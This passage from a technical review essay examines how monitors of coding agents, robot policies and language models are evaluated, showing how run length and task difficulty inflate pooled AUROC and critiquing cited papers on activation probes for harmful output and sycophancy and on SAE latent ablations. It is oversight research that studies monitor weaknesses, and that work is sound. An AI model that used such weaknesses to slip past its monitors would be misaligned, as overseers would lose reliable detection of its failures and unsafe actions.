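The retrained ranking isn't a neutral standard either, although Deshmukh and colleagues call it the gold standard. The seven falls in R² add up to 0.38, less than half of the full model's 0.79, which suggests that several inputs carry the same information. Mobility, dominant frequency and spectral slope all describe how the activity is spread over frequencies, so each may look unimportant because the others can replace it. Removing the three together would show how much of the disagreement comes from this overlap. It would also take little time, since all 90 trainings in the study took about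 five hours on a laptop.

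## Run length and task difficulty in monitors of software agents and robots

Signals from software agents and robots are often correlated, like the frequency measures in the brain-activity study, because many of them reflect run length or task difficulty. A monitor can use either of these to score well on a benchmark without detecting anything wrong in the run.

### Fourteen signals from an agent's trace

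In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) use a software agent's sequence of actions to predict whether it will fail. They label each step with an activity, such as searching, editing or running code, and build a state machine with one state per activity plus a starting state. A link from one state to another means that the second activity directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. One of their datasets, SWE-agent, has 2,000 runs of a coding agent and 24 activities, which gives 25 states. Another, SWE-smith, has 500 coding runs and ten states.

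Replaying a run through the state machine produces the monitor's input signals, including how often the agent visits each state, how many different states it reaches, how often it loops, and how surprising its steps are. For example, an activity that follows the current one an eighth of the time has a surprise of log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

To find out how much these signals overlap, the team took 14 that describe the structure of a run and reduced them in three steps:

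1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of signals.
2. Put signals into the same group if their correlation is above 0.8 or below −0.8.
3. Calculate the AUROC of each signal alone and keep the best one from each group.

The 14 signals formed five to eight groups, depending on the dataset. The largest group had five to seven members, including run length, its logarithm, activity entropy, transition diversity and recurrence rate. Cho and colleagues explain that these all reflect run length. For example, a ratio of different transitions to total steps tends to fall as a run goes on, because the agent can make only a limited number of different transitions. Ten different transitions give a ratio of 0.5 after 20 steps and 0.1 after 100.

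With one signal per group, the AUROC was 0.713 on SWE-agent and 0.655 on SWE-smith. Cho and colleagues describe the first figure as 90% of the AUROC with all the signals, which implies a full score of about 0.79. They give no matching full score for SWE-smith. The 90% makes the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already scores 0.5. The reduced set kept 0.21 of the 0.29 that the full set gained over guessing, or about 73%. (A larger set of 34 signals also scored 0.790 on SWE-agent. If that was the full set in the comparison, some of the loss came from signals outside the 14.)

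We should expect some loss at this threshold. When two signals correlate at 0.8, each leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the other's variance unexplained, and that part may help predict failure. Groups can also form in chains, where two signals that each correlate at 0.8 with a third may correlate as low as 0.28 with each other.

Cho and colleagues don't say which runs they used to pick the best signal in each group. If those runs included the ones used to compute the final score, the score is biased upward, though probably not by much. For example, if a group had six equally good signals whose errors had a correlation of 0.8, picking the best on all 500 SWE-smith runs would overstate its AUROC by about 0.02 on average. With the 2,000 SWE-agent runs, the average overstatement would be less than 0.01.

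The team also tested whether their monitor was only measuring length. On SWE-agent, length alone had an AUROC of 0.659, the structural signals alone had 0.790, and the two together also had 0.790. They conclude that the predictive information is structural. The 0.13 difference shows that the structural signals contain information beyond length. But adding length would also make no difference if the structural signals already contained it, as the largest of the 14-signal groups does. Removing all the length-related signals together would better test how much the monitor depends on length.

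### Two tasks, twenty runs

Difficulty is harder to remove than length because it need not appear as a signal. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A scorer that ignores what happens in each run assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one.

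Pooled AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. There are ten of each, so there are 100 pairs:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within-task AUROC counts only pairs of runs on the same task. All 18 of these pairs are tied, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. The scores reflect which task is harder, but an operator cannot use them to decide which attempt at a task to stop.

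The two measures are connected by a simple formula. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

In the example, w is 0.18 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82 = 0.988, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. With more tasks, w shrinks quickly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, in which three language models attempted 3,591 tasks. Only about one pair in 4,000 compared two attempts at the same task by the same model, so the within-task AUROC had almost no effect on the pooled AUROC.

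On these runs, a scorer that used only each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. For the pooled figure, it scored each run by the failure rate of the model's other attempts at the task, so that the run's own outcome did not affect its score. For the within-task figure, it gave all of a model's attempts at a task the same average failure rate, because leaving out each run's own outcome would have ranked failed runs below successful ones. If nine attempts out of ten fail, for example, each failed run would score 8/9 and the successful run 9/9.

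The 0.945 is close to a ceiling for knowledge of difficulty, because the scorer needs the results of repeated attempts. A scorer that read only the text of the task and the name of the code repository had a pooled AUROC of 0.598. Monitors that watched the runs came between the two:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
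| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate of the task and model | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The within-task AUROC rises as the run goes on, so the monitors detect something about the current attempt. It also rises among runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the loss of short runs from the later rows does not explain the increase.

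Failures were much harder to predict for a stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B. On 67,074 of its runs, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67. In a third set of runs, by 17 models, the failures of more capable models were generally harder to predict. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, but the trend is a reason to be wary of choosing signals on a weak agent's failures if the monitor will be used on a stronger one.

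### What a search for pooled AUROC selects

A wrapper that maximises pooled AUROC tends to select signals of task difficulty. In the example with two tasks, suppose the designer also has a signal that ranks a failed run above a successful one 70% of the time, whichever tasks the runs come from. Its AUROC is 0.70, both pooled and within each task. Forward selection picks the difficulty score first because its pooled AUROC is 0.90, so a designer who can use only one signal ends up with a monitor that cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task.

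The runs by 17 models show this pattern in real data. A predictor that used only the failure rate of earlier attempts had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, one that used only the current run had 0.726, and one that used both had 0.923. A search would therefore choose the history first, and adding the entire current run would then raise the AUROC by 0.029. In an ablation, removing the history would lower it by 0.197, nearly seven times as much as removing the current run, even though only the current run can help an operator decide which attempt to stop.

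A signal that changed only the comparisons between attempts at the same task would do even worse. Even if it ordered every such pair correctly, it would raise the pooled AUROC on the SWE-agent runs by about 0.0001. Kohavi and John's search subtracted 0.001 for each extra input, so with the same penalty on AUROC, the search would reject this signal.

A monitor can still learn to recognise hard tasks when all the attempts at a task are kept in the same fold. This split prevents it from memorising tasks, but it can learn that long error messages or large files usually mean a hard task, and then recognise hard tasks that it has never seen. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split their data this way, and their pooled figures were still much higher than the within-task ones.

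The designer can instead select signals by within-task AUROC, but this requires several attempts at each task, including both successes and failures. In the SWE-agent data, only 22% of model-task pairs had both. Within-task AUROC is also noisier. In one dataset with ten attempts at each task, its standard error was 0.019 across 142 tasks with mixed outcomes. If a designer compared 20 useless sets of signals on those tasks and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.536 by luck, which is as high as many of the real early monitors scored.

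Changing the score also cannot add information that the signals lack. A model trained specifically to rank attempts at the same task reached only 0.526, 0.535 and 0.547 after one, three and five turns.

### A checkpoint that reveals the final length

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the state-machine monitor and tested it on SWE-agent. On complete runs, its pooled AUROC was 0.806, close to the 0.799 Cho and colleagues reported. After one turn, its pooled AUROC was 0.565 and its within-task AUROC was 0.507.

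The re-test also showed that the choice of checkpoint can leak run length into an evaluation. Cho and colleagues measured early prediction after fixed fractions of each run, such as the first 25%. At the 25% mark, a 40-turn run is at turn 10 and a 120-turn run is at turn 30. Any signal that grows with the number of turns therefore reveals the final length, which nobody knows while the agent is still working.

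The rebuilt monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar number of turns visible. The run's final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614. Much of the apparent early warning therefore came from information about how long the run would last. For the same reason, a designer who selects signals at fractional checkpoints will favour counts and totals, which will do worse once the monitor is in use.

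Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that replays a run step by step and raises an alarm when the run crosses simple limits on cycling and on the number of different states. On SWE-agent, it raised the alarm after 32% of the run on average and had an F1 score of 0.904. This score is not evidence that the alarm is useful, because 84% of the test runs failed, and flagging every run without using any signals would have given an F1 score of 0.914.

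### A robot monitor against a clock

Length is an especially clear shared cause in robot tests. In many simulated tests, a successful attempt stops when the robot reaches the goal, while a failed one continues until the simulator's step limit. Final length can then separate failures from successes almost perfectly, and any signal that changes during a long attempt can appear to detect failure.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tested their monitor, MIND, against this explanation. MIND monitors a robot's control policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, represents the policy's internal activations as a few active units out of thousands. The team names a unit only if a particular fact, such as "the gripper is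 near the bowl", is true at least 90% of the time when the unit is active.

For each named unit, the monitor takes five numbers as input: whether the unit is on now, the shares of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on, and how often it has recently switched on or off. A logistic model combines these numbers into a score, and the alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. The team set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful training attempts would cause a false alarm.

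The rival rule used only a clock. It raised an alarm once an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of the successful ones, so by design it also had a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The team measured the delay from the point at which the attempt went wrong to the alarm. The first three rows are for a policy called OpenVLA and the last is for π0.5:

| Tasks | Median delay, MIND | Median delay, clock | False alarms, MIND |
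|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 17 steps | 49 steps | 3% |
| Object | 28 steps | 148 steps | 5% |
| Goal | 25 steps | 69 steps | 5% |
| Four tasks with π0.5 | 10 steps | 158 steps | 3% |

MIND warned much earlier than the clock at a similar rate of false alarms, which shows that it responds to something that happens well before an attempt becomes unusually long. Its AUROC of 0.991 on the π0.5 tasks is weaker evidence of this, because the AUROC covers whole attempts and final length alone might score nearly as high.

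MIND may still use elapsed time, even though the step number is not one of its inputs. A "bowl grasped" unit that has been off for 64 frames indicates that at least 64 frames may have passed without a grasp. The training labels also depend on elapsed time, so a monitor trained on them can learn that a stage is overdue. Ahmed and colleagues date a failure from the last time the robot drops the object or from a deadline, whichever comes first. The deadline is the step by which 90% of successful attempts had reached the first stage that the failed attempt never reached.

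That may well be what an operator wants. A robot that has not grasped the bowl by the usual time is reasonable cause for concern, even if the attempt as a whole has not yet run long. A fairer comparison for MIND would be a timer for each stage that raises an alarm when the next stage is late. This would require a reliable way to detect the stages, which is available in a simulator but often missing on a real robot.

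When Ahmed and colleagues removed the numbers that summarise recent frames, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on the Object tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on the Goal tasks. These numbers record both what the policy has been doing and for how long, so this ablation can't separate the two.

### Removing length from the test

For a third policy, LingBot-VLA, the team removed the effect of length by scoring only the opening frames of each attempt. On these frames, length alone had an AUROC of exactly 0.50. They compared MIND with a monitor that reads the full activations directly:

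| Task | Length | Full activations | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Lifting a pot | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The 95% interval for MIND on the bell task was 0.63 to 0.81, so neither run length nor guessing explains its score. All 24 failed attempts stopped short of the bell, and the opening frames could contain signs of that. On the pot task, 58 of the 91 failures came after both arms had grasped the pot, beyond the frames that the monitors read. A monitor may therefore score low on opening frames only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

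On a physical robot, the relation between run length and failure changed because an operator stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong. Only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt came after the failure began, compared with 64% to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation. MIND's AUROC was 0.70 when the robot put a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 when it stacked cups, and both intervals included 0.5. The best of several variants that the team had fixed in advance reached 0.84 on the stove task and caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in eight successful attempts.

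To check whether the small number of attempts could explain the drop, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the simulated monitors on equally few attempts. The median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. They attribute the difference to how little of each failure the robot data contain. A designer who chooses signals using simulated attempts that run to the step limit may therefore be choosing signals that detect a long stretch of obvious failure, which an operator would never allow.

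### Telling a monitor which task it is watching

Some robot monitors receive the task as an explicit input. *BOKBO* (2026) reports that adding a task identifier weakened the monitor's error guarantee and increased the variation between random seeds, while adding visual signals improved the guarantee. One possible reason is that an identifier divides the data by task. If 20 failures are spread over ten tasks, the monitor learns each task's risk from an average of two failures, and a different random split can change that estimate a lot. Visual signals can carry over between tasks, since a slipping cup and a slipping bowl may look alike.

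*ActProbe* (2026) combines a task label with two numbers calculated from the robot's actions. On familiar tasks, the label alone could supply much of the pooled AUROC. If a task is missing from the training data, no failures there are linked to its label, so any ability to detect failure has to come from the two action numbers. Comparisons with monitors of internal activations are therefore much more informative on unseen tasks. These comparisons should still use within-task AUROC, because a monitor could otherwise score well by separating hard new tasks from easy ones.

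A simple control for any such monitor is to train a second one on the task label alone. Its within-task AUROC will be 0.5, because every attempt at a task has the same label, and its pooled AUROC measures how well failure could have been predicted before the robot moved. If the full monitor's pooled AUROC is no higher, the pooled result gives no evidence that it detects failing attempts. A higher pooled AUROC means that the additional signals carry some information, but this may still be information about difficulty that the label misses, such as an awkward starting position.

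### When length and difficulty are useful warnings

Elapsed time is a legitimate signal if the monitor can read it during the run and it changes the probability of failure. Suppose 80% of a robot's attempts succeed, 95% of the successes finish within 100 steps, and every failure runs to step 300. Of 100 attempts, 4 successes and all 20 failures are still running after step 100. An attempt still running then has a 20/24, or 83%, chance of failing, which justifies an alarm even without any other signal. However, this alarm would wait until step 100 even if the robot dropped a bowl at step 40.

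A more complicated monitor should be more accurate than a length-only baseline or warn earlier. The baseline should use the time elapsed so far, because the final length is unknown during a run. If the complicated monitor does no better, the designer can use elapsed time alone.

The relation between length and failure may not hold in another system. In Cho and colleagues' SWE-agent data, failed runs contained an average of 54.8 loops, against 25.3 in successful ones. In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, successful runs had more loops than failed ones, 9.9 against 6.4, perhaps because the agents needed to explore. A monitor that treated loops as a warning on the first dataset would tend to flag successful runs on the second. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 coding runs, in which failed runs were longer than successful ones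 by the same agent. When different agents attempted the same task, the failed runs were often shorter.

Run length can predict failure well across tasks but not among attempts at the same task. Over the first ten turns of a set of runs by the model Laguna-XS.2, three measures of the run's length so far had pooled AUROCs 0.03 to 0.09 higher than that of the best classifier trained on the model's activations. Their within-task AUROCs were only 0.502 to 0.503, barely above chance, so length indicated which tasks were hard but gave almost no help in choosing which attempt to stop.

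Knowing which tasks are hard still helps in deciding how to allocate computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts with a fixed budget of 2 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Taking the 500 tasks in turn solved 53, while choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token solved 162. The estimates started from another model's results and improved as attempts succeeded or failed. The selection method also used each task's average token use, calculated from the complete recordings, which a designer with a new set of tasks would not have.

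Stopping runs early was much less successful. In a similar replay with another model, the team added the state-machine monitor to the policy that chose tasks and let it stop attempts after five turns. The number of tasks solved fell by 0.6 to 4.2 on average, depending on the budget, but none of these changes was clearly different from zero. When the team simulated monitors of different quality, stopping attempts began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested on real runs reached 0.50 to 0.55.

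## Monitors that read a language model's activations

MIND read a robot policy's activations through a sparse autoencoder. Designers build similar monitors for language models, which have far more signals to choose from. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. A monitor that reads every layer at a single token has 131,072 candidate signals, so a forward search would train 131,072 monitors just to pick the first signal.

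Many of these signals are nearly the same, because each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. If a layer adds a vector one-fifth as long as the total and perpendicular to it, the totals before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A search will often choose between two such layers by chance. Labelled cases are also scarce, because someone has to generate and judge each response, and well-trained models seldom give harmful ones.

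### Compressing every layer at one token

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, forecast whether a language model's response will be harmful from its activations just after the first token of the response. Their method reduces the signals in four steps:

1. For each layer, train a linear classifier to predict harm, with a lasso penalty. A coordinate's saliency is the absolute difference between its weights for "harmful" and "not harmful".
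2. Keep the coordinates with the highest saliency until they account for 35% of the layer's total.
3. Group the remaining coordinates into at most 20 clusters with similar values across the training responses, and replace each cluster with its average.
4. Multiply each layer's averages by a weight between 0 and 1, based on how well that layer's classifier did on validation data. Then train a small neural network on the averages from all the layers.

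Step 4 removes only the worst layer, because its weight is exactly 0. The neural network can undo any nonzero weight by scaling the input back up, as it could with a gate.

Averaged over five benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B, the method did much better than probes that read one layer:

| Monitor | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 60.90 | 71.50 |
| "Best" single layer | 59.90 | 70.94 |
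| ForeSight | 73.13 | 76.94 |

The layer that Wang and colleagues call best had a lower test score than the last layer, and they don't explain how they chose it. If the last layer was a candidate, they cannot have chosen by test score. They may have used validation data, where the highest-scoring of 32 similar layers leads partly by chance.

The gain of 12 points also can't be credited to the extra layers alone, because ForeSight adds clustering and a neural network. A closer comparison gives the monitor every coordinate and then compresses them. The Llama figures below are for one benchmark, HarmEval, and the Mistral-7B figures are averages over several:

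| Input | Llama: size | Llama: F1 | Mistral: size | Mistral: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 92,160 | 73.50 | 131,072 | 80.00 |
| After selection | 39,284 | 75.68 | 49,799 | 86.68 |
| After clustering | 648 | 78.50 | 640 | 88.32 |

(The paper's compression table for Llama appears to have its F1 and accuracy columns swapped. The figures here agree with its main results.)

Cutting the input to less than 1% of its size did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it, but the evidence for an improvement on HarmEval is weak. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 86 responses, of which the three versions classified 64, 66 and 68 correctly, a gain of two responses at each step.

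The sizes are also hard to reconcile with the method. Llama's layers have 4,096 coordinates each, and 92,160 isn't a multiple of that. Selection kept 43% of the coordinates for Llama and 38% for Mistral, but the rule in step 2 can't keep more than about 35%, because the 35% of coordinates with the highest saliency are always enough to reach 35% of the total saliency.

Averaging the coordinates in a cluster works well when the label depends on what they have in common. If the label depended on the difference between two coordinates, as in the example of the two thermometers in a room that warms on one side, averaging them would discard that difference.

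### A test set with one harmful response

The scarcity of harmful responses is most obvious in the results for a second model, Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues had three other language models judge each response and kept only those on which all three agreed. On HarmEval, that left 458 safe responses and nine harmful ones.

ForeSight's F1 on this benchmark was 83.06, 26.5 points above the next-best monitor, a general-purpose safety filter called Llama Guard. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful, where both monitors flagged the harmful response, ForeSight raised one false alarm and Llama Guard raised nine.

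If F1 is averaged over the two classes, one correct alarm and one false alarm give 2/3 for the harmful class and 184/185 for the safe class, an average of 83.06%. One correct alarm and nine false alarms give 2/11 and 168/177, an average of 56.55%, which matches the paper's score for Llama Guard. Both scores would have been very different if the one harmful response had been a different response.

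The validation set, which determined the layer weights, probably also contained about one harmful response. But the tuning seems to matter little. Using the same penalty, clustering and layer weights for all five benchmarks lowered the average F1 for Qwen3-8B by only about one point, from 76.71 to 75.74.

In a test that pooled the training data from all five benchmarks, ForeSight led the best rival, which reads uncompressed activations, by 3.3 points of F1 with all the data and by 0.6 with a quarter of it. Compression therefore helped less when training data was scarce, though one might expect it to help most then.

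Choosing an alarm threshold also requires enough safe cases. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the minimum number for a threshold set at the highest score among m independent safe tasks. If the true false-alarm rate at that threshold were 5%, all m tasks would score at or below it with probability 0.95ᵐ. This probability falls below 5% only when m is at least 59, so a designer with fewer safe tasks can't be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. For a 10% limit, the minimum is 29 tasks. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23, so his procedure set no threshold for it.

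In another of his tests, a monitor that averaged a language model's activations had an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold intended for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent did something unsafe. This can happen because AUROC compares every safe case with every unsafe one, but a strict threshold depends only on the few safe cases that score highest. If 6% of safe cases scored above every unsafe one and the rest scored below, the AUROC would be 0.94, but a monitor held to 5% false alarms would catch no unsafe cases.

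### A layer search described in two ways

When it is impractical for a monitor to read every layer, its designer has to choose some. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) chose layers for a probe that detects sycophancy, in which a model defers to the user's opinion at the expense of the truth. They built the probe to decide which parts of the model to retrain, but a monitor's designer could choose layers in the same way.

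The search described in their appendix is exhaustive, although they call it greedy. For each number of layers, it tests every combination of that many layers and keeps the most accurate, then picks the best across all sizes.

It is less clear which layers they searched. The appendix gives the range as the last 30% of layers, but most of the selected layers fall outside it. Gemma-2-2B, the smaller of their two models, has 26 layers numbered from 0, so the range would be layers 18 to 25, yet seven of the nine selected layers come before layer 18. In the larger model, eight of the eleven selected layers are outside the range. That model's 42 layers form 4.4 trillion combinations, too many to search exhaustively.

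O'Brien and colleagues first looked for the layers where activations differed most between sycophantic and neutral responses. They then searched for the best combination of those layers, probably by testing every combination.

The paper describes training the probe on about 1,200 prompts and evaluating it on 400 activations, but mentions no separate data for comparing combinations. If the same 400 activations were used both to choose the best combination and to measure its accuracy, that accuracy is biased upward. The reported accuracies also conflict. In one place, a probe on raw activations reaches 100% and a probe on SAE latents reaches 93% to 100%. In another, the figures are about 60% for raw activations and 80% for SAE latents, which reverses the order.

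Layer 20 also received nearly the same weights whichever other layers the team combined it with. If neighbouring layers carried the same information, we would expect them to divide the weight, as the two thermometers did. But the team trained the probe for only one pass through the data, which may be too short for the weights to shift between layers. Layer 20 isn't in the final set for either model.

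### Raw activations or SAE latents

A designer can first convert the coordinates with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as MIND does, instead of selecting among them directly. The encoder calculates how active each unit, or latent, is. The decoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each latent's activity by that latent's fixed direction and adding up the results. A latent often responds to something a person can name, such as passwords, while a single coordinate rarely does.

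Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used SAE latents to monitor software agents. Just before each step, their monitor reads the agent's activations at four or six layers and predicts whether the step requires a tool, such as a search or a calculation. Skipping a necessary tool call can spoil every later step. They also trained a probe directly on the raw activations, and tested both on held-out steps from the training source and on a benchmark that neither probe had seen:

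| Agreement with the correct decision | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out steps, raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Held-out steps, SAE latents | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| New benchmark, raw activations | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| New benchmark, SAE latents | 87.6% | 77.7% |

On familiar data, scores were 6.5 points lower with SAE latents for one model and 9.6 points lower for the other. On the new benchmark, each kind of input scored higher for one of the two models. Some loss is expected because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly and discards what it can't reconstruct. Tatsat and Shater accept the loss because an operator who investigates an alarm can look up which latents caused it.

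A designer could train both kinds of probe, choose between them on validation data for each task, and measure the chosen probe on test data. That would show whether having SAE latents available improves the final monitor, which is a stricter test than finding one task where they do better.

### Zeroing ten latents, and zeroing 200

To find out how much the monitor relies on its top latents, Tatsat and Shater set them to zero and ran the same probe again, without retraining it. They did this on ten steps for each model and counted how often the yes-or-no decision changed:

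| Model | Latents set to zero | Decisions changed | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
| GPT-OSS | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma | 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
| Gemma | 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.058 |
| Gemma | 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

They conclude that the signal is concentrated in a few latents in GPT-OSS and spread over many in Gemma.

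Evidence spread across many latents would have this effect. Suppose two probes each put the log-odds that a tool is needed at 2, a probability of 0.88. In the first probe, ten latents contribute +2.5 in total and the rest contribute −0.5. Zeroing the ten leaves −0.5, so the probability falls to 0.38 and the decision changes. In the second probe, 2,000 latents contribute 0.001 each. Zeroing 200 of them leaves 1.8, so the probability falls only to 0.86. The second probe depends on its latents just as much as the first, but no small group of them can change its decision.

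However, the training method could have caused the difference. The GPT-OSS probe used the lasso and 200 latents, while the Gemma probe used an elastic net and 2,000. An elastic net adds a penalty on squared weights, which favours dividing weight among duplicate latents. A weight of 1 on one latent gives a squared penalty of 1² = 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each of two identical latents gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The lasso's penalty is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour spreading the weight. Training both probes with the same penalty and number of latents would show how much of the difference comes from the language models.

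Zeroing more latents does not always have a larger effect, because some latents count for a tool call and others against it, and removing both kinds can partly cancel out. In the GPT-OSS results, zeroing 20 latents changed the probability by 0.384 on average, compared with 0.431 for zeroing ten.

Ten steps are too few to estimate how often decisions change. The 95% interval for 4 out of 10 is 12% to 74%, and for 1 out of 10 it is 0.3% to 45%. If five of the twenty decisions changed and the model had no effect on which ones, a split at least as uneven as four and one would occur about 30% of the time. The average change in probability is a better guide, because it doesn't depend on how close each step's probability was to the threshold.

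Changed decisions also don't show that the monitor became less accurate, since some may have corrected mistakes. To find out whether it did, Tatsat and Shater would need to compare its accuracy on all of the nearly 2,000 held-out steps before and after zeroing.

### The monitor's input and the model's own computation

That test removed latents only from the probe's input and left the language model's computation unchanged. As Tatsat and Shater point out, the results therefore don't show whether the agent uses those latents when it decides to call a tool. Testing that requires changing the activations inside the model and letting it continue from there.

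The two experiments can produce different results because a language model's later layers can make up for the damage, which researchers named the "Hydra effect" in 2023. A linear probe has no later layers, so nothing compensates for a missing input unless someone retrains the probe.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, removed latents from GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Some latents responded strongly to particular names. Removing one reduced the model's preference for the corresponding name by 0.7 logits, the units of the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. But with fifteen such latents removed at once, the model still gave the right answer on 98% of prompts.

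Later layers may have compensated for the removed latents, but the result could also have occurred without compensation. The correct name normally led by 3.73 logits, so a loss of 0.7 would still leave it ahead by about 3. If most of the fifteen latents belong to other names, removing them would have little effect on any one prompt. The fifteen also account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the same information may be present elsewhere at the same layer. To isolate compensation, a researcher could remove the latents again while holding the later layers at their original outputs, then compare the effect with that of the first removal.

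Wang and colleagues also changed a model's activations. They moved the state after the first token away from the direction that their classifiers associated with harm, then let the model finish its response. The share of harmful responses fell from 79.3% to 70.0%. But a change of the same size in a random direction lowered it to 74.4%, so more than half of the drop may come from disturbing the activations in any direction. The classifiers' direction therefore has at best a modest influence on what the model writes next.

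### A dominant direction that inflates importance

Researchers often rank SAE latents by how much the language model's predictions worsen when they set each latent to zero. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that which latents rank highest can depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. They trained SAEs on the same model and data with different seeds, and counted two latents as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

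The cause is a few extremely large activations, which make most of the variation lie along one direction. In the middle layers of the models tested, that direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce this direction, but can do so in many ways.

For example, suppose activations have three coordinates, the dominant direction is the first one, and the SAE has to reproduce (12, 0, 0). A single latent with direction (1, 0, 0) can do it with an activity of 12. So can two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activity of 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Another training run may learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. The cosine similarity between a latent from the first pair and one from the second is 0.36, too low for them to match.

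Setting one latent of the first pair to zero changes the reconstruction to (6, 8, 0), which has an error of 8 in a coordinate where the original was zero. Delisle and Tan found that errors like this, outside the dominant direction, accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they checked. The latents that produce these errors make up about 1% of the total but received up to 66 times their proportional share of the importance.

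Ablation therefore overstates the importance of each of these latents, which is the opposite of its error with the two thermometers. When one latent is removed, nothing offsets its partner's effect on the monitor's output.

They propose two remedies:

- Remove the dominant direction before training the SAE, and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where the top-ranked latents had been the less reproducible ones, the share of the top 50 that recurred in another run rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.
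- Keep the existing SAE, but leave any latent with a squared cosine similarity of 0.01 or more to the dominant direction out of the ranking. This raised the share to between 77.5% and 96%.

The problem depends on the model and on how the SAE was trained. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for 70% and 78% of the variance, the top latents already recurred about 90% of the time. SAEs trained with a penalty on the total activity of the latents also avoided the problem. In the example, the pair needs a total activity of 20 and the single latent only 12, so the penalty favours the single latent.

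A monitor's accuracy hardly suffers, but the explanation may be unreliable. When Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 latents for four text-classification tasks, removing the dominant direction changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, an operator who receives a list of the model's most important latents might have received an almost entirely different list with another random seed.

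The dominant direction can also make an SAE seem more complete than it is. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Much of the information useful to a monitor is likely to be in that remaining variance.

### One meaning, several latents

A designer with hundreds of latents might group highly correlated ones together, as Cho and colleagues did with their fourteen signals. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a kind of redundancy that this would miss, in which two latents can add nearly the same thing to the activations but on different occasions.

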